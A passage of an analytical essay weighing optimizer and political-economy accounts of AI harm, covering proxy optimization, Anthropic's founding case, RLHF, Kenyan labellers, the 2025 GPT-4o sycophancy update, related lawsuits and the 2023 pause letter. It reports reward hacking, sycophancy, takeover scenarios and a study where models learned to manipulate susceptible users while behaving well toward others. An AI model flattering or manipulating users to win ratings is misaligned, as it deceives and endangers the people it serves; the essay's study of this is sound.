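| 10 | 8.2 | 1% | +7.6 |
| 100 | 8.9 | 9.5% | +3.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.0 | 63% | −28 |

A program will almost certainly recommend a good plan if it looks at ten, but it will probably recommend the harmful one if it looks at a thousand. The hospital's motive, the patients and the rating are the same in every row, and only the number of plans searched changes.

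The results also get better before they get worse. A hospital that went from one plan to ten would have excellent evidence that more searching helps patients. This would be true up to a point, but the hospital's own data would not show where that point was. The hospital could ban the painkiller once it noticed the problem, but then the highest score would go to the next harmful plan that nobody had thought to ban. A program that could act as well as recommend would have more ways to get a high rating, such as interfering with the survey.

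But the result assumes that the harmful plan scores higher than every good one. If patients had given the painkiller an 8, a longer search would have been *safer*, because it would nearly always find an ordinary plan with a higher rating. So whether optimizing a proxy ends badly depends on where the proxy's errors are, and in particular on whether the highest scores go to things people would hate.

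Anthropic's founders had a related worry about "outcome-oriented learning", which Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes as training in which a system tries different strategies until it gets the desired result, so that the result alone determines the strategy. The company preferred to reward individual steps that the system could justify to people. In the hospital, a doctor would have to approve the reasoning behind a plan, and would probably reject the painkiller. But a doctor's approval is also a proxy, and a strong enough search might find a plan whose reasoning merely looks good to doctors.

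### The contested premises

People who reject the optimizer account reject different parts of it. One disagreement is about timing, which Häggström himself calls a delicate question.

Others dispute orthogonality. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in a paper that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out that killing people to make paperclips is wrong. Häggström replies that they confuse facts with values, because a machine could know that people consider something wrong and still have no goal that gives it a reason to care. He seems right about what is possible, but his reply doesn't tell us what to expect of a language model, which learns from an enormous amount of human writing. Anthropic suggested in 2023 that larger models should have a more accurate picture of human values and learn them more easily. If so, the developer's job is to get the model to act on values it already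 represents, which may be easier than teaching them from nothing.

Some safety researchers also doubt that an AI with misaligned goals would try to take over. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 specialists, held between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven accepted to some degree the scenario in which a misaligned system seizes control, two explicitly rejected it, and the rest did not address it directly. One of the two, Alex Turner, pointed out that language models had not turned out to take requests too literally. If someone asks for a short program that prints a cute message, the model usually writes what the person had in mind, without needing pages of conditions. Turner thought an AI takeover was possible, but only if a human asked for it.

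Turner's observation is good evidence against the version of the fear in which a machine takes an instruction too literally, but weaker evidence against the proxy version. The hospital's program didn't fail by misinterpreting an instruction, and a model could correctly interpret what its developers meant and still have learned to do whatever scored well. Researchers have since run experiments to test whether trained models become like this. Instrumental convergence also comes in degrees, since money and computers are much more useful to a system that works by itself for weeks on a difficult task than to one that answers a single question and stops.

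Häggström concedes that the claim about dangerous goals is "not literally proven", but thinks it would be foolish to ignore it. That position is reasonable for a risk this large, though it supports research and caution more clearly than it supports any particular business plan.

### From the argument to a frontier lab

If capable AI is so dangerous, it is odd to start a company that builds it. Anthropic published its explanation in March 2023.

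The founders' reasoning began with "scaling laws", formulas that several of them worked out in 2019 for how much a model improves when developers make it larger and train it on more data. The improvement was regular enough that they expected it to continue, and they expected somebody to build the systems it made possible. They wrote that they would have preferred a transition that took centuries, but had to prepare for the faster one they expected.

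They also thought that nobody knew how to train a very powerful system to reliably behave well, and they compared the difficulty to that of a chess novice trying to spot a grandmaster's bad moves. Because predictions about AI are so often wrong, they wanted to learn by experiment, and they argued that the experiments needed large models. Some dangerous behaviour might appear only in systems close to human ability, some safety methods do not work at all on small models, and if large models turned out to be dangerous, researchers would need them to prove it.

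Anthropic concluded that the world needed an institution that could work with frontier models and also put safety first. It did not assume it knew how hard it would be to make AI safe. If safety was easy, its research would help deliver useful products sooner. If safety was hard but achievable, its techniques might prevent a catastrophe. If safety was practically impossible, its job would be to collect the evidence and "sound the alarm" so that others would stop.

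One of Anthropic's methods was Constitutional AI, which Amodei described in the 2023 interview. He thought training on human ratings made it hard to say why a model behaves as it does, because the only explanation is an average of many raters' opinions. In Constitutional AI, the developer writes a list of principles. The model answers a question, a second copy of the model checks the answer against the principles, and training pushes the model towards answers that comply. People can read the principles, but the second copy's judgement is still a proxy, and an ethics researcher would want to know who wrote the list.

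The case for building frontier models shows that safety researchers need access to them, but owning the company is only one way to get it. Anthropic itself planned to let an independent organisation evaluate its models, so it evidently thought outsiders could do some of the work. The case still has some force, because studying how a model changes during training is harder from outside, and a rival might refuse to let anyone in. But it also depends on the claim that Anthropic would behave better than its rivals under the same commercial pressure.

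In *Anthropic*, his published notes on the 2023 essay, Matuschak finds no defence of that claim. He writes that founders, investors and employees will all face strong incentives to go faster, and that a company that says it will resist them needs to explain at length how. He also finds no account of how Anthropic's actions would affect other labs. This is slightly harsh, as Anthropic did acknowledge that its safety research might speed up the release of dangerous technology, and that its work might bias its view of AI progress. But these acknowledgements are short, and most of the long essay is about the technical programme. The political-economy account would lead a reader to look for the gaps Matuschak describes.

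### Fossil fuels and the charge of speeding up the race

The blogger Scott Alexander found the closeness between AI safety advocates and AI companies odd. He compared it to Exxon and Greenpeace belonging to one "fossil fuel community", going to the same parties and regarding their work as complementary. Two of the largest safety teams worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and people worried about AI had helped to found all three leading labs. By the time he wrote, Anthropic had raised $580 million, most of it, according to Alexander, from people persuaded by the promise of safety.

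Alexander mostly argued against breaking with the companies, though his comparison could easily be read as a call to do so. He thought public shaming would do the most harm to the companies most responsive to criticism, and would give the lead to firms that cared less. The companies also employed safety researchers and gave them access to the latest models. He asked whether it would be better for OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040 or for Facebook to build it in 2044, and said he had made up the dates. The answer depends heavily on those dates. If a slowdown allowed thirty more years of research instead of four, it might be worth losing the more careful company.

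Alexander's defence also assumes that the careful company doesn't change the speed of the race. That could be false because of race dynamics, in which competition makes each firm take more risk than it would if its rivals held back. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* traces its accusation to the founders' work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, before Anthropic existed. In 2017 Amodei had written a 26-page internal essay arguing that machine intelligence depended essentially on scale, and Roose credits it with turning OpenAI towards large language models. Amodei's team also pioneered training on human ratings. Anthropic acknowledges that safety researchers debate whether this "really" counted as safety research, since it also makes money, but insists that it did.

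That method can be both, because it makes a model easier to direct, and people will pay for a model they can direct. Amodei has described similar "synergies" at Anthropic, telling Fortune that "businesses value trust and reliability". If safety research sells, companies will do more of it voluntarily, which is good, but the sales also fund the next, more capable model.

The evidence is mixed on whether Anthropic sped up the AI race. The best evidence in its favour is that it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not release it, saying that it preferred to use the model for safety research. It began to release Claude only after the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. Anthropic therefore did not start the race to release public chatbots, although it could have. But Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the boom in generative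 AI might have come more slowly without the rivalry between the two firms. A company can speed up its competitors without releasing anything if they expect it to release something soon.

Neither piece of evidence settles the matter, because nobody can observe what would have happened after 2021 without Anthropic. Google and Meta had the money and staff to build large models anyway. But the charge is stronger for the founders' earlier work, since Anthropic itself credits their team with leading the effort to train GPT-3, which it describes as arguably the first modern large language model.

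The suspicion is common inside the safety field too. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports that support for the leading companies, and the race that resulted, was among interviewees' most frequent answers when asked what mistakes the movement had made. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for public pressure on the labs, criticised the idea that OpenAI and Anthropic would voluntarily build AI safely. She thought people in AI safety were too fond of clever behind-the-scenes schemes, and that educating the public was more robust.

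Anthropic moved away from the research project that OpenAI had announced and now sells models to businesses on a large scale. *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amodei admitted in February 2026 that the company struggles to balance safety with commercial pressure. Gebru's institute has no models to sell, so it avoids this conflict but also has much less influence over what the labs build.

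### The TESCREAL critique

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres object to the beliefs behind the whole enterprise. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping schools of thought that are widespread in the AI industry: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to a sympathetic columnist in Prospect, Torres treats the first four as versions of transhumanism, the hope that people can use technology to overcome the limits of their bodies and minds. The columnist adds that rationalism, a movement for improving one's reasoning, influenced both effective altruism and longtermism, which gives great weight to people who may live in the distant future.

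Gebru and Torres trace transhumanism to eugenics, and see the pursuit of AGI as a small, wealthy group's continuation of the same project. On this view, people who warn that AI will destroy humanity and people who promise that it will save us both treat a hypothetical machine as the most important thing in history, and so give less attention to those whom existing systems harm or leave out. The *Prospect* columnist also questions whether we know enough to help people in the far future. International development is full of failed attempts by outsiders to solve problems they did not understand, and future people are more distant still.

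Much of this account is historically accurate for Anthropic. Effective altruists and rationalists funded the company early on, and the ideas Häggström summarises came largely from writers in those circles.

The usual reply is that an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. Häggström argues that critics who want people to stop talking about extinction should explain what is wrong with the argument for it, and that they rarely do. The hospital example illustrates his point. It has no premise about future generations, space colonies or improving the human species, so someone who despised all seven schools would still have to accept the arithmetic. Shared intellectual origins are also a poor guide to policy. The investor Marc Andreessen has happily called himself a TESCREAList and wants AI development to go as fast as possible, while many others the label covers want to slow it down.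 Because the label covers both sides of this disagreement, it can't be used to determine which side is wrong.

(Häggström is not entirely consistent here. Having found the critics' arguments weak, he goes on to speculate about the psychology behind them, which is much the same move as tracing longtermism to its founders.)

A claim's origins matter when the evidence for it is mostly judgement. In 2023 Amodei put the chance that AI goes badly wrong at perhaps 10% or 20%. He did not base that figure on a calculation, so it is fair to ask who he is, what his friends believed and what he stood to gain. Origins also matter for priorities. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to found effective altruism, argues that even a small chance of AI wiping out the countless people who might live in the future should rank with climate change as a priority. Someone who rejects longtermism can dismiss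 that argument without addressing how AI systems work.

If Amodei's odds are right, though, the risk to people alive today would be reason enough for alarm, even without counting future people. Gebru thinks the odds are baseless, and on this point she disagrees with him about what AI systems will be able to do.

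## Training ChatGPT on human ratings: the paid raters and the flattering model

Dario Amodei's group helped develop training on human ratings before it left OpenAI. OpenAI later used the method to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. Safety researchers saw this as an early sign that a large model could learn to do what people asked. But in April 2025 an update made ChatGPT flatter its users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

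### From comparisons to a chatbot

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Paid contractors first wrote good answers to sample requests, and the model learned to imitate them. The training on ratings then had four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same request.
2. A contractor ranks the answers from best to worst. Ranking nine answers produces 36 comparisons between pairs.
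3. OpenAI trains a second program, the reward model, to predict those comparisons by giving every answer a score.
4. The chatbot answers many new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and an automatic procedure adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

If the reward model scores answer A *d* points higher than answer B, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of half a point means 62%, and a lead of two points means 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible under this formula.

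Nobody reads the answers in the last step, which is what makes the method affordable. About 40 contractors supplied InstructGPT's ratings, and they could never have judged every answer that the training used. But a reward model can be badly wrong about answers unlike the ones it learned from, so OpenAI also subtracts a penalty when the chatbot moves away from the model it started as. Training therefore looks for the behaviour with the highest value of

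average score − β × drift

where drift measures how far the probabilities of different answers have moved, and β is the price of moving them. A low β means strong optimization, because the chatbot can change a great deal in pursuit of a slightly better score.

Suppose someone shows a chatbot a mediocre business plan, and it can reply honestly or with flattery. Before training on ratings, it flatters 10% of the time. Raters slightly prefer flattery, choosing it in 62% of comparisons, so flattery scores half a point higher than honesty. The best trade-off between scoring well and staying close to the original model then multiplies the starting odds of flattery by e^(0.5/β), where β sets the penalty for moving away from the original model.

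| β | Share of flattering replies after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15% |
| 0.25 | 45% |
| 0.1 | 94% |

The raters and their mild preference for flattery are the same in every row. They chose the honest reply 38% of the time, but strong optimization still nearly eliminated honest replies. (Real training stops short of the best trade-off, and real replies come in more than two kinds.) As with the hospital's painkiller, whether optimization causes harm depends on where the proxy is wrong. If raters had slightly preferred honesty, the same procedure would have removed the flattery.

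InstructGPT was a success by the standards of early 2022. Raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks that required sticking to a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3. But it did no better on two tests of social bias. The raters also agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so there was no single human preference for it to learn.

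In its acknowledgements, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* credits Stephanie Lin and Owain Evans with an early warning that an automatic test of truthfulness was overstating the gains of the models trained on ratings. A second proxy, which OpenAI was using to check the first, also gave scores that were too high. The acknowledgements also thank Kate Crawford, a leading writer on the labour behind AI, for feedback on the approach, so the people doing the work had some awareness of the ethics tradition's questions.

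### The workers in Nairobi

OpenAI also needed to stop ChatGPT from repeating abusive text from the internet. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), an investigation for *TIME*, traced how the company got the data to do this. The workers read passages of text and labelled them as sexual abuse, hate speech or violence, rather than ranking ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI used the labels to train a detector that could block abusive output before it reached a user and help remove abusive text from the training data of later models.

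OpenAI hired Sama, a San Francisco contractor that markets itself as an "ethical AI" company. From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama's office in Kenya, where around three dozen people in three teams worked on them. Perrigo reviewed hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviewed four of the workers. Sama disputed much of what he found.

| | Workers and documents | Sama's reply |
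|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay per hour | About $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; one worker said managers repeatedly refused individual sessions | Individual and group sessions, available at any time |

A worker who labelled 250 passages in a shift would have had just over two minutes for each, and some passages were more than 1,000 words long. Even by Sama's figure, a worker would have had less than eight minutes. All four workers described mental scars, and one had recurring visions after reading a description of sexual abuse. For comparison, the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour at the time.

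OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, six to nine times what the workers took home. Sama said this rate also had to cover its infrastructure, benefits and supervisors. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and had understood that workers could refuse assignments without penalty. It said Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care.

Sama ended all its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early. It said it did so because OpenAI's instructions for a separate pilot project collecting images had included illegal categories. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted the material. But four employees remembered managers blaming bad publicity from an earlier *TIME* story about Sama's work for Facebook. Most of the labellers moved to lower-paid work without the bonus of about $70 a month for explicit content, and some lost their jobs. One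 told Perrigo that they had protested to management that the work was how they provided for their families.

Four interviews can't show how common the injuries were, but there is later evidence of similar harm. The Facebook story led to a lawsuit in Kenya and a vote to form a union, according to Columbia Journalism Review. In late 2024 lawyers in the Kenyan litigation filed medical reports showing that a psychiatrist had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 former Facebook moderators, who had worked for the same contractor. *Scroll. Click. Suffer.*, published by the labour-rights group Equidem in 2025, documented more than 60 cases of serious psychological harm, based on interviews with 113 data labellers and content moderators in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines. In January 2025 contract workers in California sued Scale AI, which had supplied some of InstructGPT's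 raters, alleging that the company had exposed them to disturbing material without adequate protection. Scale said it warned workers and let them opt out.

None of these groups is a random sample. People who sue or volunteer for interviews are more likely to have been hurt, and moderators who watch videos of killings have a harder job than people who read about killings. Still, the diagnoses are good evidence that this kind of work can do lasting damage.

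OpenAI described the labelling as "a necessary step" in reducing violent and sexual content, and in a sense it was. People concerned with harm to users see that a few dozen labellers, working for a few months, spared a very large number of users from abuse, while people concerned with harm to workers see that the labellers had to view that abuse instead. Both views are accurate, but it becomes a problem when a company reports the benefit to users as safety and treats the harm to labellers as a staffing matter for its contractor.

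The harm to the workers was partly avoidable. The contracts were worth about $200,000 in total, and by the time the story appeared, investors were discussing a valuation of $29 billion for OpenAI. Doubling the budget to pay for better wages, slower shifts and more counsellors would have cost less than a thousandth of one percent of that valuation. The workers went without these improvements because they had no way to insist on them. This closely fits the political-economy account, and the optimizer account doesn't address it. But higher wages would not have made the passages less horrible to read, and a charity that wanted the same filter in 2021 would also have needed people to read them.

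### The April 2025 update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. It was strikingly sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with or flattered people regardless of the truth. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that when one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations praising hunger and dizziness, ChatGPT provided them.

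OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (April 29, 2025), the company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, so the model became "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI also said that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025), explains that OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several scores at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety, helpfulness and popularity with users. The April update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added newer data. Each change looked good separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main score, "which had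 been holding sycophancy in check".

A small increase in the weight given to thumbs ratings can make training encourage flattery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flattering reply loses one point on the main score and gains two from thumbs ratings. If thumbs ratings count for 30% of the total, flattery lowers the total by 0.1 points, and training discourages it. At 40%, flattery raises the total by 0.2 points, and training encourages it, even though most of the weight is still on a score that penalises flattery.

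OpenAI had several chances to notice the sycophancy before release. The new model did well on automatic tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off. OpenAI says that it had to choose between their impressions and the favourable results, and that it chose the results, a decision it now calls "the wrong call".

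The A/B test could hardly have caught the problem because it judged the model partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which the new training score also rewarded. A model that had learned to get thumbs-up ratings would do well on a test that counted them. This is reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the measure used in training without doing what the measure was meant to capture.

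OpenAI began correcting the model on the Sunday by changing its standing instructions, then restored the earlier version over the next two days. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let doubts about a model's behaviour block a launch even when its metrics are good.

The company is the only source for most of this, and it would obviously rather admit to a technical mistake than to a commercial motive. Its account is still fairly credible, because it includes the embarrassing admission that the company overruled its testers. But it doesn't explain why the company was in such a hurry. Nothing in either explanation suggests that users would have suffered from waiting another month for an update the company expected to be "fairly subtle".

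### The lawsuits over users' deaths

Sixteen-year-old Adam Raine died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. According to their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), the complaint alleges that GPT-4o fostered his psychological dependence, validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him instructions.

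Adam Raine died two weeks before the April update, so it cannot have contributed to his death. His parents' case, and many of the later ones, concern GPT-4o's ordinary behaviour. If the plaintiffs' claims are right, the update made an existing fault obvious, and reverting it returned users to a product that could already do serious harm.

The Raines argue that ChatGPT is a defective product. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that they rely partly on strict product liability, under which a company can owe damages for a defect even if it took reasonable care. There was some precedent for such a case. In a suit over another firm's chatbot, Character.AI, a judge had let most of the family's claims proceed and rejected the argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family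 of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) notes.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It blamed Raine's "misuse" of the product and pointed out that its terms forbid asking for advice about suicide, according to TechSpot. It also said that the complaint quoted his chats selectively, and it gave the court the full transcripts under seal, PC Gamer reported. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response "disturbing". The terms of service are a weak answer to a claim about a 16-year-old in distress, but the missing context could matter a lot, and outsiders cannot read it.

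One of OpenAI's own statements helps the plaintiffs. The company said in August 2025 that some of its safeguards might not work in longer conversations, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). Someone who has come to depend on a chatbot is likely to have long conversations with it.

More suits followed. On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped 12 suits, including the Raines', into one proceeding and halted the individual cases until a new judge took over, according to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026). OpenAI had supported the grouping, which the Raines had opposed. In a memorandum to the court, the lawyers who asked for the grouping listed design features that they blame for fostering dependence, including "heightened sycophancy", a memory that stores intimate details, and human-like mannerisms.

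In April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to stop a parallel death case that OpenAI wanted to leave to the state court. According to the Daily Journal, he reasoned that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the particular risks a company knew of, and that these might differ between self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI faces claims of both kinds. Edelson PC also represents families of victims of a February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The families allege that OpenAI's safety staff had identified the shooter as a threat eight months earlier and that its leaders overruled a recommendation to tell the police. OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert the police. The alleged decision was made by managers, so explaining it doesn't require a theory about reward models.

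Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on one day in October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida had sued in June, so courts in nine states are due to consider many of the same claims. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of advertising its products as safe when they were not. They also cite sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulated users to keep them engaged. In the same week, Tech Justice Law (2026) and other firms brought new private suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old, Mathias Habib. The firms expect these suits to join the San Francisco proceeding, where the central claims are still allegations.

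Suicide rarely has a single cause, and a complaint gives only the facts one side chose. The number of deaths is also hard to interpret, because some of OpenAI's hundreds of millions of users would have died by suicide whatever the chatbot wrote. The transcripts are better evidence because they can show whether ChatGPT encouraged a particular person at a particular moment, though a court must still decide how much that contributed to the death.

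### A two-by-two test

The plaintiffs blame the flattery on profit, and OpenAI blames it on a badly balanced set of scores. OpenAI was a commercial company and was also optimizing for approval, so its record alone can't distinguish between these explanations. The table below uses hypothetical cases to change one factor at a time. "Optimization" means how hard training pushes the model towards answers that people approve of, and each cell gives the amount of flattery expected under a strict version of each explanation.

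| | Weak optimization of approval | Strong optimization of approval |
|---|---|---|
| **Commercial developer** | Political economy: much. Optimizer: little. | Both: much. |
| **Non-commercial developer** | Both: little. | Political economy: little. Optimizer: much. |

The accounts can be tested where they disagree, as they do about a non-commercial developer that optimizes strongly. The best evidence on that case is an experiment in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues, a largely academic team with no customers to retain, trained small models to win positive feedback from simulated users in settings such as therapy-style conversations and requests for advice. The models learned to manipulate users to get good ratings. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned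 to identify them and behaved properly towards nearly everyone else.

That is a serious result for the optimizer account, and it is alarming for anyone who relies on averages, because a model like this would look fine in an A/B test. But the study's users were simulated, and they were easier to exploit than many real people would be. The team also started from a model that Meta had built, so only the stage of training that produced the manipulation was non-commercial.

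OpenAI supplied a rough natural experiment in how weaker and stronger optimization affect a commercial developer's model. The company had the same owners, investors and competitors on April 23 as on April 25, but the flattery increased sharply when the training changed, so ownership cannot explain the difference. The earlier version was hardly free of flattery, as OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for some time. It had also been trained on ratings, so the comparison doesn't include a model without any such optimization.

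In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic gave models a short biography of a user and then asked a question on politics or philosophy. Larger models tended to give the answer that such a user would like, even before any training on ratings. That would be awkward for the optimizer account, because it suggests that some flattery comes from imitating human writing, which is full of people agreeing with one another. However, the blogger nostalgebraist later ran one of the same tests on OpenAI's untuned models and found no such tendency at any size, so the starting level of flattery apparently depends on the model.

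*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, gives clearer support from the ratings themselves. It tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. In a large set of human comparisons, matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer a rater preferred. People, and the reward models trained on their choices, sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Optimizing harder against a reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others, so the simple curve in the business-plan example does not hold for every kind.

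A defender of the political-economy account could reasonably reply that the table separates the strength of optimization from ownership, when the pursuit of profit is one of the main reasons to optimize for approval. Myra Cheng and colleagues provided evidence for this incentive in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company that needs returning customers therefore has a reason to tolerate flattery, and perhaps to avoid investigating it closely.

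On this reading, profit influences whether a developer rewards approval, and optimization then shapes how the model responds to that reward. The evidence fits this combination better than either explanation alone. Removing the profit motive would therefore help only if the new owner stopped rewarding approval.

Raters' working conditions may also affect the result, though neither account usually mentions them. A rater with two minutes for an answer can tell whether it sounds confident and friendly, but often can't check whether it is true. With more time and expertise, raters would judge answers more accurately, so training a model to maximize their ratings would do less damage, even when pushed far. The evidence of rushed work at Sama comes from labelling abusive text, so this explanation is only a plausible guess for the people who rank answers. If it is right, paying raters properly is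 also a technical safety measure. Better pay would not have prevented the April 2025 update, because the new ratings used in it came from ordinary users pressing a button.

The political-economy account explains most of what was avoidable in Nairobi, including the wages, the pace and the lack of support, and it gives a likely reason why OpenAI released a doubtful update without waiting. The optimizer account is needed to explain why the model behaved in a way that OpenAI's own published rules discouraged. How far each account explains the deaths depends on what managers knew, which the lawsuits may yet reveal. If internal documents show that they knew flattery kept vulnerable people talking and left it in place, then the apparent training fault was for some time a business decision.

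## The 2023 letter asking for a pause, and the quarrel over present and future harm

In March 2023, less than four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about dangerous technologies, published an open letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked every AI lab to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Its notes cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the paper behind Timnit Gebru's departure from Google. On March 31 the paper's listed authors replied that the letter's signatories were afraid of the wrong things, and the two traditions have been having some version of that argument ever since.

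### The letter, the reply and the extinction statement

The signatories wanted a public, verifiable pause that covered all the key developers, and they wanted governments to impose it if the labs could not arrange one quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. The letter has 31,810 signatures, including those of Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, but no frontier lab agreed to the pause.

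The letter was only partly about extinction. Of the four questions listed near its start, the first two are about machines that flood the news with propaganda and automate away jobs, and the other two are about nonhuman minds that might replace people and about losing control of civilisation. The signatories also asked for audits, watermarks that identify synthetic media, and liability for harm that AI causes.

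Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, agreed with some of these proposals, including the watermarks, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, and listed three: companies exploiting workers and taking data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power. They wanted laws that would make companies document their training data and answer for what their products generate. They also wanted the people AI affects most to have a say, such as artists, gig workers, immigrants facing automated border controls, and the workers who filter disturbing content.

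Gebru and colleagues went too far in saying that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms from AI. Its first question was about propaganda, and they had just endorsed its proposal for marking synthetic media. But they were right about workers and data, which the letter does not mention. They also had good reason to resent the Future of Life Institute for citing their paper in support of a sentence about the risks of "human-competitive intelligence", because the paper had argued that language models understand nothing.

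Margaret Mitchell, who also co-wrote the paper, had a more practical objection. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, she said it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. That is a problem for a pause meant to be verifiable, since OpenAI had not published the model's size. She added that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

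Two months later, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among those who signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said in the release that governments and industry were grappling with immediate risks such as misinformation, and also needed to confront the risk to human existence.

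The sentence gives no probability, date or remedy. Leaving these out probably helped it attract signatures, but how much priority the risk of extinction should get depends on all three.

### Four things that "long-term" can mean

Three years before the letter, Prunkl and Whittlestone warned in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) that researchers were using "near-term" and "long-term" for several distinctions at once, and they separated four of them.

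| | Usually "near-term" | Usually "long-term" |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability** of the system | Exists or soon will | Far more advanced |
| **Impact**, meaning when the effects fall | Now or very soon | Far in the future |
| **Certainty** about the harm | Well understood | Speculative |
| **Extremity** of the harm | Any size | Very large |

Each dimension is a matter of degree, and a problem can be "near" on one and "far" on another. A program that unfairly denies people loans today uses current technology, but the inequality it adds to could last for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers were neglecting cases like this, and did most of their own work on them. Conversely, a system far more capable than today's could cause its worst harm soon after somebody builds it, which might be next year.

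Mixing up the four leads people to answer arguments that nobody made. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni replied to Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it any time soon. Two of Bostrom's defenders pointed out that his argument had never relied on it arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the actual disagreement was about how important and tractable the problem was for people working on it at the time.

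The 2023 reply has a similar ambiguity. When Gebru and colleagues contrast "imaginary" digital minds with "very real and very present" exploitation, they make one claim about certainty and another about timing. Someone could accept either without the other, for example by thinking that dangerous AI is decades away but almost inevitable, or that it will arrive within two years if it arrives at all.

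### The arithmetic of priority

People tend to be less certain about a possible harm the more extreme it is. The standard way to weigh size against uncertainty is to multiply the size of the harm by its probability. Counting only the people now alive, about 8 billion, work that cuts the chance that everyone dies by one percentage point saves 80 million lives in expectation, meaning on average over many imagined repetitions of history.

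No single project is likely to cut the risk by a whole percentage point, though, so it helps to break the sum up. The expected number of lives that a project saves is

8 billion × *p* × *r* × *u*

where *p* is the chance of the catastrophe without the project, *r* is the share of that chance the project would remove, and *u* is the share of this benefit that the world would lose by starting later instead of now. Suppose a funder could spend the same money on a present harm and save 10,000 lives for certain. (All these numbers are invented.)

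| *p* | *r* | *u* | Lives saved in expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 100% | 800,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 100% | 800 |
| 10% | 0.0001% | 100% | 800 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 1% | 8,000 |

The project on extinction ranks far above the project on present harm in the top row. Each of the other rows changes one number, and each change reverses the ranking. In the second row, the catastrophe is much less likely. In the third, it is as likely as in the top row, but people can do almost nothing about it. In the last, it is so far off that people could start decades from now, when they know more about the systems involved, and do nearly as well. So two people with the same values could easily rank the projects in opposite orders.

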